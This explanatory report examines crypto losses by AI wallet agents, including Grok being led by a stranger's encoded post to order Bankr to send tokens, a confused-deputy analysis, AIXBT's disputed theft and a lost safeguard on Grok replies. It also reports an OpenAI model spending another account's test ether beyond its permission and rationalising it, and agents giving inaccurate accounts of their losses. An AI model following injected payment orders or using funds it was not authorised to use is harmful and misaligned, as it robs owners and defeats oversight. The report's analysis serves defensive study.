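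| Grok replies in plain English | Answering the question | Bankr says that Grok issued the instruction |
| Bankr sends the tokens | Carrying out orders posted by wallet holders | Bankr announced the transfer, and Base recorded it |

The stranger deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate relied on what other X users had written about it. John says that nobody ever recovered the exact text. BeInCrypto says the message was coded but doesn't name the code, and John mentions encoding only as a common technique in similar attacks. Grok posted on X that it had suffered a prompt injection, but a chatbot's explanation may only repeat what people are posting. Bankr's statement is stronger evidence because the company could presumably see which post had triggered the payment.

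Without the post, it is hard to say why Grok complied or whether the encoding was needed to get past a refusal. The fault at Bankr is easier to judge, because the request was ordinary text from a known account by the time it reached Bankr, which had to decide whether that account's replies should move money.

Reports also differ on how the membership token got into Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto and John say that the attacker gave it to Grok, and John traces the gift to an address named ilhamrafli.base.eth, citing posts by an X user called Jeremybtc. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, which qualifies nearly every claim, also says the attacker reportedly sent it. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified the token in the wallet before the attack, and The Insider, a Russian outlet that follows CryptoSlate, says the attacker discovered it there. The gift seems more likely, because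 the reports of it name a sender and CryptoSlate's wording doesn't rule it out. The Base ledger could settle this, since it records the sending address and time of an NFT transfer.

It is less clear whether the NFT had any effect. John writes that it let Grok's side sign and broadcast transfers without manual approval, and Cryptoast writes that Bankr checked for it before paying. But a Bankr support page describes the original Club NFTs as commemorative collectibles that do not grant membership, which now comes with a paid subscription. The page is undated but names AI models from 2026, so Bankr could have written it shortly before the theft or after it, and may have changed the rule after the theft. If the NFT already had no effect in May, the theft needed less preparation than most reports suggest.

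If the token did widen the wallet's rights, that was a separate design mistake. Anyone can send a token to any address, so strangers can grant any permission that depends on holding one. This does little harm when the token unlocks a discount or a better model, but it is dangerous when the token removes a limit that protects the holder, particularly if the holder is a chatbot whose operators aren't watching the wallet.

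### A confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to a protected directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

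Grok's account was in the same position as the compiler. Under Bankr's rule, Grok's account had the right to spend from the wallet, but the stranger did not. The stranger supplied the amount and the recipient, and Grok passed them on under its own name. Like the operating system, Bankr correctly identified who had made the request, but it did not check whom Grok was writing for.

Grok fits the role of deputy better than Bankr, though Bankr could also be called the deputy because its software could get a transaction signed and ended up using that power for a thief. Bankr was acting for the account it took to be the wallet's controller, and it had identified that account correctly. The stranger's words had already gained authority when Grok repeated them. Bankr wrongly assumed that the account posting a request is also the one making it.

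That assumption is often wrong for a chatbot. A person who translates a sentence for a stranger isn't asking for what the sentence says, and readers normally understand this from the conversation. Bankr apparently treated Grok's translation of someone else's request as a request from Grok. Freysa lost its pool when the model called a function whose only effect was to pay, whereas Grok wrote text that became a payment only because another program interpreted it as a payment request.

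Unlike Grok, the compiler had been given its access deliberately, by the people who ran the computer, because it needed that access for its own work. Grok gained its authority automatically when its account first interacted with Bankr, and BeInCrypto reports, citing the founder, that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Grok didn't need to spend anything to answer questions. The transfer passed every check that Base applies, but no owner had told the agent what it could spend, so it had no set limit to exceed.

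The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make the request carry the authority of the person who started it. Bankr could have treated a chatbot's reply as a request from the account that the chatbot was answering. The stranger's message would then have been an attempt to spend from the stranger's own wallet. X's programming interface tells developers which account a post replies to, so this rule is possible to apply. The rule would miss instructions that Grok picked up from a web page or from a post further up the conversation. Refusing all payment orders from accounts that answer the public would be simpler and safer.

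CryptoSlate lists a filter on Grok's output among the controls that could have changed the outcome, and it probably would have helped. But xAI would have to know about every service that treats posts on X as commands, and anyone can start a new one without telling xAI. Vadim, an AI-agent specialist quoted by Cryptoast, argues that developers should stop building systems that accept a model's text as authority to move money, rather than try to make models smarter. Taken literally, this would rule out most wallet agents, since their payments begin as text from a model. His point holds in a narrower form: a model may propose a payment, but something else has to establish that the owner allows it, and nothing did so for Grok's wallet.

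### The safeguard that the rewrite dropped

According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, so that one language model could not pass injected instructions to another. Bankr later rewrote the agent completely and did not carry the rule over. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto both report this account, and it matches what the founder announced in March 2025. The admission is more believable because it is unflattering, but it comes from the only party that could see the code.

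A rule like this is easy to lose in a rewrite. Developers quickly learn about broken token swaps because users complain, but a missing block on one account has no visible effect until somebody tries to exploit it. An automated test that sent Bankr a payment request from Grok's account and checked for a refusal would probably have caught the omission before release.

Bankr also understood the danger of letting an AI agent tag its bot freely. Its *Twitter Agent Skill*, a set of instructions that users can install to have an AI agent run their X account, forbids the agent to tag @bankrbot unless a person has approved that specific post. The stated reason is that Bankr carries out transactions when a wallet-linked account tags it. Posts that contain a wallet address, or that combine the word "send" with a token's symbol, also need approval. An audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), dated 23 April,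 describes these rules, so they existed at least eleven days before the theft. By CryptoSlate's account, Grok's reply tagged @bankrbot and asked it to send tokens, so under these rules it should have been held for approval.

The instructions had no effect on Grok because xAI had not installed them and had no reason to. They work only if the agent that posts follows them. The block that was lost applied at the point of payment, in code Bankr controlled, so it covered Grok without any action by xAI. A service that turns public text into payments can't rely on everyone who writes that text to follow its safety rules.

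After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also told users they could limit which internet addresses may use an API key (the password a program uses to connect to Bankr), restrict a key's permissions, and stop Bankr from acting on X replies. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, while CryptoSlate says they were already available. Restrictions on API keys would not have helped, because the order came through X. Disabling X replies would have, but someone responsible for Grok's account would have needed to know about the wallet and turn the feature off, since it was on by default.

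Other wallet-level limits might also have stopped the transfer. Bankr's undated support page *Protecting Your Account* lists a default limit of $500 per payment, and roughly 350 times that amount left Grok's wallet.

The restored block names only one account. Any other chatbot that answers strangers on X and has a Bankr wallet is open to the same trick. Its operators may not know the wallet exists, since a single interaction with Bankr is enough to create one. Bankr could adopt a broader rule and refuse orders from any account with X's label for automated accounts, which its instructions tell users to apply before they let an agent post.

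### The money that came back

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. Since the thief had sold the tokens, the 80% presumably refers to their value and not to the original DRB. Some reports that CryptoSlate reviewed describe the retained part as an informal bug bounty, a reward that companies pay for reporting security flaws.

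According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force rejects that description and calls the case plain theft. The group says the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. The sequence of events fits the Task Force's view better, because someone testing security in good faith has little reason to sell the tokens at once and delete the account. Recovering the money depended on the thief's agreement, and the thief may have agreed only because people had worked out who they were.

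The returned money went to Bankr, according to BeInCrypto, and talks about the rest are with DRB holders. Under Bankr's own rule, the wallet belongs to whoever controls Grok's X account, and xAI controls that account.

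## Were AIXBT and the 14 Bankr wallets tricked or broken into?

The evidence that anyone fooled a language model is weak in both cases. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets on X, sent a stranger 55.5 ETH. Someone probably broke into its control panel, although some reports at the time said it had been tricked. On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its users' wallets. Several news sites reported that the trick used in the Grok theft had worked again. The cause is unsettled, but the known facts fit stolen keys or credentials better than a fooled chatbot.

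### AIXBT's tip of 55.5 ETH

AIXBT is built on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents, and went online in late 2024. It became one of the most closely watched market commentators among crypto traders. Holders of its token can use the AIXBT Terminal, which analyses market data and sentiment.

The wallet that lost the money was connected to Simulacrum, which, like Bankr, carries out transactions written in social-media posts. If AIXBT's account posted a reply that tipped someone, Simulacrum sent the ether. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) calls the wallet a "simulation wallet" used to build model portfolios. Because the ether was real, that is probably a misreading of "simu wallet", a nickname used in one of AIXBT's posts.

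The theft happened at about 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the 55.5 ETH at $106,200, and other reports round the loss to $100,000. Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH*, a repost of a Cryptonews article, includes a public post in which Simulacrum confirmed a tip of 55.50 ETH. The post links to the transaction on Basescan, a site for looking up transactions on Base.

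The agent's maintainer, who goes by rxbt, said an intruder got into a secure dashboard for the agent and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payment. He said this was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the agent's core systems were unaffected. His team paused the dashboard, changed servers and replaced its keys.

AIXBT's account gave a different explanation. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes it as saying it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon" and had learned a hard lesson about automating large transactions. The account also gave the loss as 30 ETH. After rxbt's denial, it stopped saying it had been baited and promised better security after a server migration.

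### Which account of the AIXBT theft is more likely?

The agent's posts are weak evidence. Like Grok's post about its own loss, they may only have repeated what people on X were saying, and the model probably didn't have access to its dashboard's login records. The agent also got the amount wrong and changed its explanation after its maintainer published one.

rxbt's account is more specific. He gave a time, a point of entry and the number of replies, and the repairs he described are the ones a team would make after a break-in. If a stranger's post had fooled the model, new servers and keys would have done nothing to prevent a repeat. The Block thought that the attacker had apparently coaxed AIXBT through a series of posts, but it doesn't quote any message that did the persuading, and neither does Protos. Posts from the attacker would also fit a break-in, since a queued reply needs a post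 to reply to.

He had a reason to prefer the explanation that the dashboard was breached. AIXBT's token was down more than 21% that day, and it is easier to convince people that a team has fixed a dashboard than that it has fixed a model that can be tricked. The admission was still embarrassing, because it meant that anyone who got into the dashboard could spend from the wallet. The Block noted at the time that nobody had published a detailed technical breakdown. The evidence favours a break-in, but it rests on the account of one person who was in a position to know and had a stake in the answer.

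Outsiders can check the payment's amount, time and recipient, and whether the money left in one transfer or two. Invezz's *aixbt token plunges 6 after security breach exposes ai trading flaws* (2025) describes two transactions, while Simulacrum confirmed a single tip. If there was only one transfer, one of the two queued replies triggered no payment, perhaps because it was a test or it failed.

The ledger would show the same transfer whether AIXBT was tricked or broken into. Any posts still on X would help a little more. If the stranger had written nothing that a model could take as a reason or an instruction to pay, rxbt's claim of a break-in would become much more likely. An elaborate appeal for money wouldn't refute that claim, because an intruder could have written one as cover. The dashboard's logs would settle the matter, but only the team has them.

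Many reports of the theft nonetheless describe a manipulated model, partly because of confusion over the word "replies". rxbt wrote that the intruder had queued two "replies", meaning posts that would go out under AIXBT's name. The Cryptonews article quotes him correctly but then describes them as two fraudulent prompts that instructed the bot to transfer funds. The AI Incident Database entry, which relies on that one article, has "Fraudulent Prompts" in its title. The Block wrote that the replies had prompted AIXBT to pay, which makes them sound like messages from the public, and its summary attributes the claim of "malicious prompting" to the maintainer, who had denied it. Invezz wrote that the hacker manipulated the AI into approving the transactions, but a few lines later reported rxbt's statement that the AI was not compromised.

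rxbt's wording suggests that the intruder queued finished replies and the software published them, in which case the model had no part in the theft. But he didn't say exactly how the queue worked, and the intruder could have queued prompts instead. The model would then have written the tip itself, acting on a stranger's text that reached it through a channel meant for its operators.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

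Bankr paused swaps, transfers and token launches as a precaution after users reported compromised wallets. It then said it had "identified an attacker was able to access 14 bankr wallets" and promised to reimburse all losses. Bankr did not explain in the announcement how the attacker had got in.

The next day, Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, posted that the attack had exploited the "trust layer between automated agents", specifically an interaction between Grok and Bankr that allowed unauthorised signing. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reproduces his post, which is in Chinese except for a quoted English passage. He cites a reply by @bankrbot, Bankr's own X account, as his source.

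The company posts announcements from that account, but the language model also uses it to answer users, and it was answering questions about the breach as it unfolded. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes the agent telling one user that their balances were already zero and that confirmed transactions could not be reversed. An employee could have written the reply that Yu Xian quoted, but it may well have been the model's guess, perhaps based on the many posts about the theft of 4 May.

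Yu Xian's post reads as a tentative inference from that reply, with wording close to "it seems". Later versions dropped the caution. SlowMist's incident database files the breach under social engineering, meaning deception, and describes prompt injection between Grok and Bankr with inputs such as Morse code. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) reports that Grok decoded a Morse message in the earlier theft, on 4 May. The mention of Morse code in the entry for 19 May suggests that someone used details from the first case to fill in the second. If the articles that repeat the explanation all go back to one reply from a bot, their number doesn't make it more credible.

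### A fooled chatbot, stolen keys or stolen sessions

Apart from its source, the Grok explanation has another problem, which is that it doesn't easily fit how Bankr works. A post can spend only from its author's wallet, so fooling Grok would give access only to Grok's wallet. To empty 14 other wallets, the attacker would have needed those 14 accounts to post payment orders, or a second fault that made Bankr spend from the wrong wallet. The Merkle doesn't explain how Grok's output could have reached other people's funds. The attacker would also have had to get past the stronger block Bankr put on Grok's account after 4 May.

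Part of this difficulty disappears if some of the 14 accounts belonged to chatbots that answer strangers, because an attacker could have fooled each of them separately, as the attacker of 4 May had fooled Grok. Grok would then have had no role, and each chatbot's account would have posted a payment order that its owner could find. One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, had a wallet tied to a project called Kelly Claude AI assistant, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). The thief took his ether and left his memecoins. Bitcoinist does not report that Allred found such a post. He said that there was no sign of anyone else logging into his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist takes to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way.

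Bankr's advice to victims also fits stolen keys. It told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device, cancel other programs' permission to spend their tokens, and check their computers and phones for malware. If somebody had only fooled the bot, the old wallets would have been safe again as soon as Bankr fixed it. But some of the advice reads like a standard checklist. The wallets were on Privy's servers, so malware on a user's phone would be more likely to steal a login than a signing key. Bankr may not have known the cause when it gave the advice.

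Three weeks later, *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the smart-contract auditing firm QuillAudits, listed Bankr among six projects that had lost funds to compromised keys. QuillAudits had more time than the first reporters, and its explanation fits the facts better than the Grok one, but the newsletter gives no evidence for it. It explains the month's larger thefts step by step but lists only a name and an amount for Bankr.

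A thief with general access to the wallets' keys would probably have emptied more than 14 wallets, and could have sent transactions straight to the network despite Bankr's pause. The small number suggests that the attacker had narrower access, or chose only wallets worth emptying.

The security chief of Halborn, another blockchain security firm, raised the possibility of a fault at the custodian or in session tokens. A session token, which is unrelated to the tokens people trade, is a string that a website gives a user's browser or app after login to keep the user logged in. Anyone who copies it can act as that user until it expires. Stolen session tokens would explain how an attacker reached a limited set of wallets without the keys, and perhaps why Allred saw no unfamiliar login. Like the other explanations, this is still a hypothesis.

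Bankr's promise to pay everyone back is slight evidence that the fault lay with the company or one of its suppliers, since a company has less reason to cover losses from malware on its customers' phones. Bankr might also have made the promise to keep its users. SlowMist recorded that Bankr had opened an investigation, and QuillAudits, writing on 10 June, cited no findings from it. Bankr said publicly that an attacker was able to "access" the wallets, which is compatible with every explanation.

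### How much the 14 wallets lost

The reported losses run from $150,000 to $440,000, partly because the figures count different things.

| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Yellow | Total for all 14 wallets |
| $150,000 | Bitcoinist | The most that users reported losing from one wallet |
| $170,000 | The Merkle | Minimum total for the 14 wallets, with no origin given |
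| $170,000 | QuillAudits | Bankr's loss in May, with no date given |
| $440,000 | Yellow | Funds held by three addresses linked to the attacker |
| $440,000 | SlowMist | Amount lost |

Yellow's total is probably one wallet's loss mistaken for the sum. If one user lost $150,000, the total for all 14 wallets must be higher. Bitcoinist reports that nobody had confirmed the total. If that user's figure and The Merkle's minimum are both roughly right, the other 13 wallets lost about $20,000 between them, or about $1,500 each.

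The figure in QuillAudits' newsletter could refer to the theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May, which took tokens worth about $174,000. The newsletter lists Bankr only once for that month, although money left Bankr wallets twice.

SlowMist got the $440,000 figure by adding up what the attacker's addresses held. Those addresses may also have held the attacker's own money or money from other thefts, and the total would miss anything already moved elsewhere. The users may therefore have lost more or less than $440,000, although SlowMist's database lists that amount as their loss.

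### A test for persuasion

A case should count as persuasion only if there is evidence that the model produced the call or post that moved the money, and that someone's text was in its context when it did.

Freysa's first game passes the test because the log contains both the winning message and the call. The theft of 4 May passes because Bankr admitted that the order came from Grok, even though the stranger's original post is gone. If rxbt is right about AIXBT, a person wrote the replies and the model chose nothing, so the case fails. If the intruder instead queued prompts and the model then wrote the tip, the case passes and should be listed as both a break-in and a persuasion. For the 14 Bankr wallets, nobody has produced a message that fooled a model or shown that a model ordered the transfers, so the case should be listed separately, as cause unknown.

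An agent's explanation of its own behaviour and the involvement of an AI company are both common evidence, but neither should be enough on its own to decide whether an agent was tricked or broken into. AIXBT's account and possibly @bankrbot's reply show why an agent's explanation isn't enough. As for the involvement of an AI company, The Merkle supports its claim of a trend in attacks on AI systems by saying that "another AI-enabled platform, Echo" had suffered a similar attack a day earlier. This is presumably Echo Protocol, whose loss SlowMist attributes to a leaked administrator key that let the attacker create 1,000 unbacked tokens. SlowMist doesn't mention a language model in its description.

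A reader who searches databases and papers for prompt attacks would find AIXBT several times and might mistake the repetition for confirmation that the theft was a prompt attack. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* puts the dashboard breach and "malicious prompts" in consecutive sentences, as though they were established parts of one sequence. The reference list of *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) includes a headline with the claim that the ether vanished "just because of two messages".

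Counting AIXBT and the 14 Bankr wallets as cases of manipulation would change the total a lot because there are so few cases. Freysa's first pool and the tokens taken from Grok's wallet in May 2026 total about $221,000. Adding AIXBT and the 14 wallets would raise that to roughly $500,000 to $770,000, depending on the figure used for Bankr. Most of that money would then come from cases in which nobody has shown that a model was fooled.

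*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes insurance under which an agent's operator registers limits in advance, such as a maximum payment or a list of allowed recipients. Any payment outside those limits counts as a breach, so the insurer doesn't need to find out whether anyone persuaded the model. Under such a policy with a low enough limit on tips, AIXBT's payment would have been a breach whether the agent was tricked or broken into, provided that the software had recorded the amount.

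How to prevent the next loss depends on the cause. A model that strangers can talk into paying needs a check on what it may pay for, while a breached dashboard needs better control over who can log in. A cap on each payment would have reduced AIXBT's loss under either explanation, but it might not have helped Bankr's users. If the attacker had their signing keys, he or she could easily have bypassed any limit that existed only in Bankr's software.

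## How do wallet agents misuse funds when nobody attacks them?

A wallet agent can lose or misspend money without reading any hostile messages. It can act on a wrong idea of what its wallet holds, publish its own signing key, or spend funds without permission. There is a case of each from 2026, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Case | Fault | What left a wallet | Who describes the cause |
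|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, 22 February | Lost state: the agent no longer had a record of what it owned | 52.4 million memecoins, about $250,000 on paper | The agent's owner |
| Owockibot, February | Leaked key | About $2,100 | A reposted account |
| OpenAI research model, 26 June | Exceeded authority | Test-network ether with no market value | OpenAI, which ran the model |

According to ForkLog (2026), Kevin Xu, head of a company called Alpha AI, gave an agent a portfolio and asked it to earn $1 million, and the agent lost everything. If the story is accurate, this was an ordinary trading loss rather than misuse, because the agent traded badly with money it had permission to trade.

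### The agent that gave to beggars

Lobstar Wilde was a personal project of Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework that lets a language model use files, web search and online accounts on its owner's behalf, and it had its own account on X. According to ForkLog, Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, on 20 February 2026 and asked it to turn that into $1 million. HODL FM (2026) dates the launch a day later and quotes Pash's announcement that he had told the agent to "make no mistakes".

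The brief sounds looser in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the retrospective he wrote as pashpashpash. In it, he says he told the agent to be itself, have fun and do whatever it wanted with the money. Neither version limits the size of a payment.

Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent, LOBSTAR. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and made it the recipient of trading fees, much as Grok's wallet received fees from DRB. The agent developed a routine of picking someone begging in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, sending them the tokens and posting a mocking comment. Pash traces this routine to a book by Georges Bataille about squandering surplus wealth. The posts attracted traders, whose fees went back into the wallet.

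### How a crash removed the balance but kept the habit

Pash describes OpenClaw as having three layers of memory. The first is the conversation context, a running record of messages and tool calls that is also saved to a transcript file on disk. The second is a set of workspace files with notes about the agent's personality, tools and longer-term knowledge, which the software adds to the prompt at the start of every session. The third is a search index over those notes, which lets the agent look up passages by meaning.

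When the context is nearly full, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary written by the model. Just before that, it prompts the agent to save anything important to its notes. This "memory flush" is meant to preserve details such as balances and recent transactions.

Lobstar Wilde's session crashed before that could happen. The agent had produced a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected any request containing it. Because the call stayed in the transcript, every later request failed before it reached the model. When Pash checked on the morning of the transfer, the agent had been inactive for more than six hours.

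Pash tried to start the compression by hand, but that also needs a model call, which failed with the same error. The flush didn't run because the software triggers it only when the context approaches its limit. He had to open a new session with an empty context.

The notes survived, so the new session had the agent's personality and tools. But the agent had never written down the gift of 5% of the LOBSTAR supply, so the gift was missing from the notes and from the search index, which covers only the notes.

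Pash then told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. It resumed its routine of buying tokens for beggars, but it did not learn its wallet balance. Pash writes that this knowledge existed only in the dead session. That is probably too strong, because he also says that the agent read the old transcripts, which should have included its balance checks. The agent may have missed the balance because it was reading the file for a different purpose.

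Soon afterwards an X user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and that he needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its wallet, which held 52.4 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

The correct amount was a subtraction:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

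The agent used only the balance after the purchase, which gives the right amount only if the wallet held no LOBSTAR beforehand. At the price that made the whole holding worth $250,000, $300 would have bought about 63,000 tokens, and the agent sent more than 800 times that number.

Losing the session was only part of the fault, because the balance was on the public ledger the whole time and a query before the purchase would have returned it. The agent didn't need that query while its context still contained the figure. After the crash it did, but the routine it had recovered from the transcripts apparently didn't include one. In Patlan and colleagues' notation, an item had dropped out of the stored history h_t, and the model produced an action that made sense given the remaining history. An attacker who tampers with an agent's memory can exploit the same dependence on stored history, but here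 a long tool name triggered the failure.

### What the 52.4 million tokens were worth

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $300 | What the agent spent on the gift |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient reportedly got for the tokens |
| About $250,000 | Paper value when the agent sent them |
| $440,000 to $450,000 | Paper value after the price had risen |

Many headlines used the highest figure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), another of the monitor's AI-generated entries, gives $441,000, as does SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. But Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts the value at the time of the transfer at about $250,000. ForkLog agrees, and explains that the tokens rose to $440,000 only later. The transfer itself probably contributed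 to that rise.

ForkLog also reports that Treasure David sold the tokens for about $40,000, which is 16% of their paper value when he received them. The gap comes from the size of the market. Suppose all trading took place in one pool with *x* LOBSTAR tokens and *y* dollars' worth of SOL, and that the pool followed the common rule of keeping *x* times *y* constant. The last price is then *y/x*, and someone who sells *q* tokens receives

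y · q / (x + q)

The paper value of those tokens is *q* times *y/x*, so the seller gets the fraction *x / (x + q)* of it. For that fraction to be 16% with 52.4 million tokens sold, the pool must have held about 10 million tokens and about $48,000 in SOL, so no seller could have taken $250,000 out of it. The sale would also have cut the price by about 97%.

The real sale may have used several pools or happened in stages, and the formula ignores fees. But the formula still roughly shows why a holding several times larger than its market can't be worth its last price. If the agent had sold the tokens itself that morning, it would probably have got about $40,000 too, though selling them gradually might have brought in more. That makes $40,000 a better estimate of the loss than $250,000 or $441,000.

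Pash didn't lose even that much of his own money, since the tokens had been a gift. He reports that LOBSTAR's total market value passed its earlier level within an hour, as people traded the coin to mock the agent or join in the fun, and that the fees went to the wallet. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, up from $50,000 three days earlier. He doesn't say how much of that was SOL and how much was LOBSTAR, so some of the gain may be paper value as well.

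### A decimal error or a publicity stunt?

ForkLog reports a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a program's unformatted output and sent 52.439 million. Sikder also describes the transfer as a thousand times the intended amount and attributes it to a software bug.

It seems unlikely that the agent chose the right amount and then multiplied it by a thousand, because it sent everything it had. Such an error would have matched the wallet's whole balance only by coincidence. Solana memecoins also usually have six decimal places, so confusing the smallest units with whole tokens would give an error of a million, not a thousand. The evidence for a thousandfold error is that a thousandth of the transfer, 52,439 tokens, was worth about $250 when the agent sent it, which is not far from 4 SOL.

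One version of the theory avoids the coincidence. The agent may have checked the balance, misread 52 million as 52 thousand, and found that this was about what $300 should buy. Sending the full balance would then have seemed right. This would explain why the model didn't notice that $300 can't buy 52 million tokens at that price, a question Pash's account raises. The crash would still be needed to explain why the agent expected the wallet to hold nothing else, so both explanations could be true.

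Pash's account deserves more weight because he had access to the agent's logs and Branch apparently did not. Pash quotes the error message from the crash, but not the lines in which the agent read its balance, which would show whether it had misplaced a decimal point. The agent's own explanation does not help, because it posted that it had tried to send four dollars, when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

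The best argument that the mistake was a stunt is that it brought the agent so much attention and money. The agent's post about it had 600,000 impressions, the account reached 17,000 followers, and the wallet earned a fee on every trade in LOBSTAR. The only source for the cause is Pash, who had a financial interest in the attention.

Still, an accident seems considerably more likely than a stunt. Nobody could have known that the price would recover, and a stunt would have meant handing 5% of the supply to someone who could crash the market by selling. The recipient did promptly sell. The agent was already attracting attention with gifts of $300. Pash's explanation is also mildly embarrassing, because he blames his own oversight and a version of OpenClaw that he had not updated. Anyone can trace the $40,000 on the ledger, which could settle some of the doubt, since a staged gift would probably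 have gone to someone connected to Pash.

### Did the beggar manipulate the agent?

Treasure David's message was in the agent's context, and the model made the call that moved the tokens, so the case meets the test for persuasion rather than a break-in. That doesn't establish that his message caused the loss. He asked for 4 SOL, and the agent decided to give him about that much, but it sent 52 million tokens, which nothing in his message could have led it to do. The message can account for only about $300, roughly 0.1% of the tokens' paper value.

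Manipulation is a doubtful description even of the $300 gift the agent intended. Pash calls the story made up, and blaming a lobster for tetanus reads more like a joke than a serious attempt to deceive. The agent was not visibly moved by the story, and posted that it would laugh if the uncle died. It was looking for people to give money to as part of its own running joke, and the begging story gave it an occasion to do so. The message was not prompt injection either, because the agent took it as a request rather than an instruction. The gift was also authorised, since Pash had allowed the agent to spend as it liked.

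The strongest reason to call it manipulation anyway is that the habit was public. Pash describes a timeline full of people begging and calling the agent king, and they had plainly learned what worked. Asking was free, and a person with twenty accounts could have asked twenty times. At $300 each, the original $50,000 would have covered about 167 gifts. Some people did try to cheat the agent later that day, when it paid strangers $500 each to carry out small tasks. It disqualified three who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images and search results, but nobody knows how many fakes it accepted.

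The OECD classes the case as a malfunction, which seems right, but attributes it to a misread request for a donation. The owner says the agent understood the request well enough but was mistaken about its own wallet. This matters for preventing a repeat, because a cap on outgoing payments would have blocked the transfer whoever asked for it, while a filter on incoming messages would have found little to stop.

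### Owockibot's published key

According to a reposted story, Owockibot, an agent that works on Base, published the signing key to its own wallet in February 2026, denied having done so, and lost about $2,100. Without a first-hand account from its builders, the amount lost and the denial are weakly supported.

The agent could publish on GitHub, where the account owocki-bot (2026) posted four public documents in just over seven hours on 5 February. Three are draft plans for weekly payments to active users, referral rewards and a way for agents to rate one another, and the fourth is a sketch of a homepage. Two of the drafts went up a minute apart. These posts don't show that the key got out through GitHub, but if an agent posts at that pace and nobody reads its drafts first, a key copied into one of them is public before anyone can remove it.

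Deleting the document afterwards doesn't help, because people run programs that search public code for keys, and nobody can cancel a key. The owner can only move the funds to a new address before someone else does. Someone presumably stole Owockibot's money, but they didn't need to fool the model or break into anything. The loss was limited to what the agent's wallet held.

An agent can't publish a key that never enters its context. ElizaOS keeps keys inside its plugins for this reason, and a leak like this one implies that Owockibot's model could read the key, or at least a file that contained it. The denial, if it happened, is weak evidence against the leak. A model in a new session may have no record of what it posted in the last one, as Lobstar Wilde had no record of its tokens, and models also sometimes deny things that are in their context.

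### OpenAI's model and somebody else's test ether

On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model spent ether from an account that belonged to neither the company nor the model's user. The ether was on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum programs, where the currency has no market value. OpenAI published an incident report on 15 October, which The Block (*OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization*, 2026) and other outlets quote at length.

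The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the incident happened during its training. The model was asked to update a prototype crypto trading app and deploy the app's contracts on Sepolia, a test network. Deploying a contract there requires a fee, as it does on the main network, and the model had no funded wallet.

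The model first tried to get free test ether from services that give it to developers, a legitimate approach, but failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose credentials are public knowledge among developers. One had enough ether, so the model signed with that account's key, used its ether to pay the fees, and deployed the contracts.

The network accepted the transaction because it was signed with the right key. Unlike in the other cases, nobody responsible for the funds had given the model the key. A spending limit on the developer's wallet would have made no difference, because that wallet wasn't involved.

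Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes a line in the instructions that allowed the model to deploy contracts if it could not find existing ones. Deploying costs money, so one might read the line as permission to find the funds. OpenAI rejects that reading. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the report states that the company "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently". OpenAI's position is more convincing, because permission to do a job doesn't normally include permission to pay for it from a stranger's account.

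The model's reasoning log contains the question of whether using the funds was ethical, followed by the answer that it was, because the credentials were public, so anyone could take the money at any time and it was "effectively abandoned", and because Sepolia ether was worthless anyway. But test ether was useful even though it has no price, and the model had just failed to get any for free. Somebody had also put the ether in the account, and the idea that they had abandoned it was a guess.

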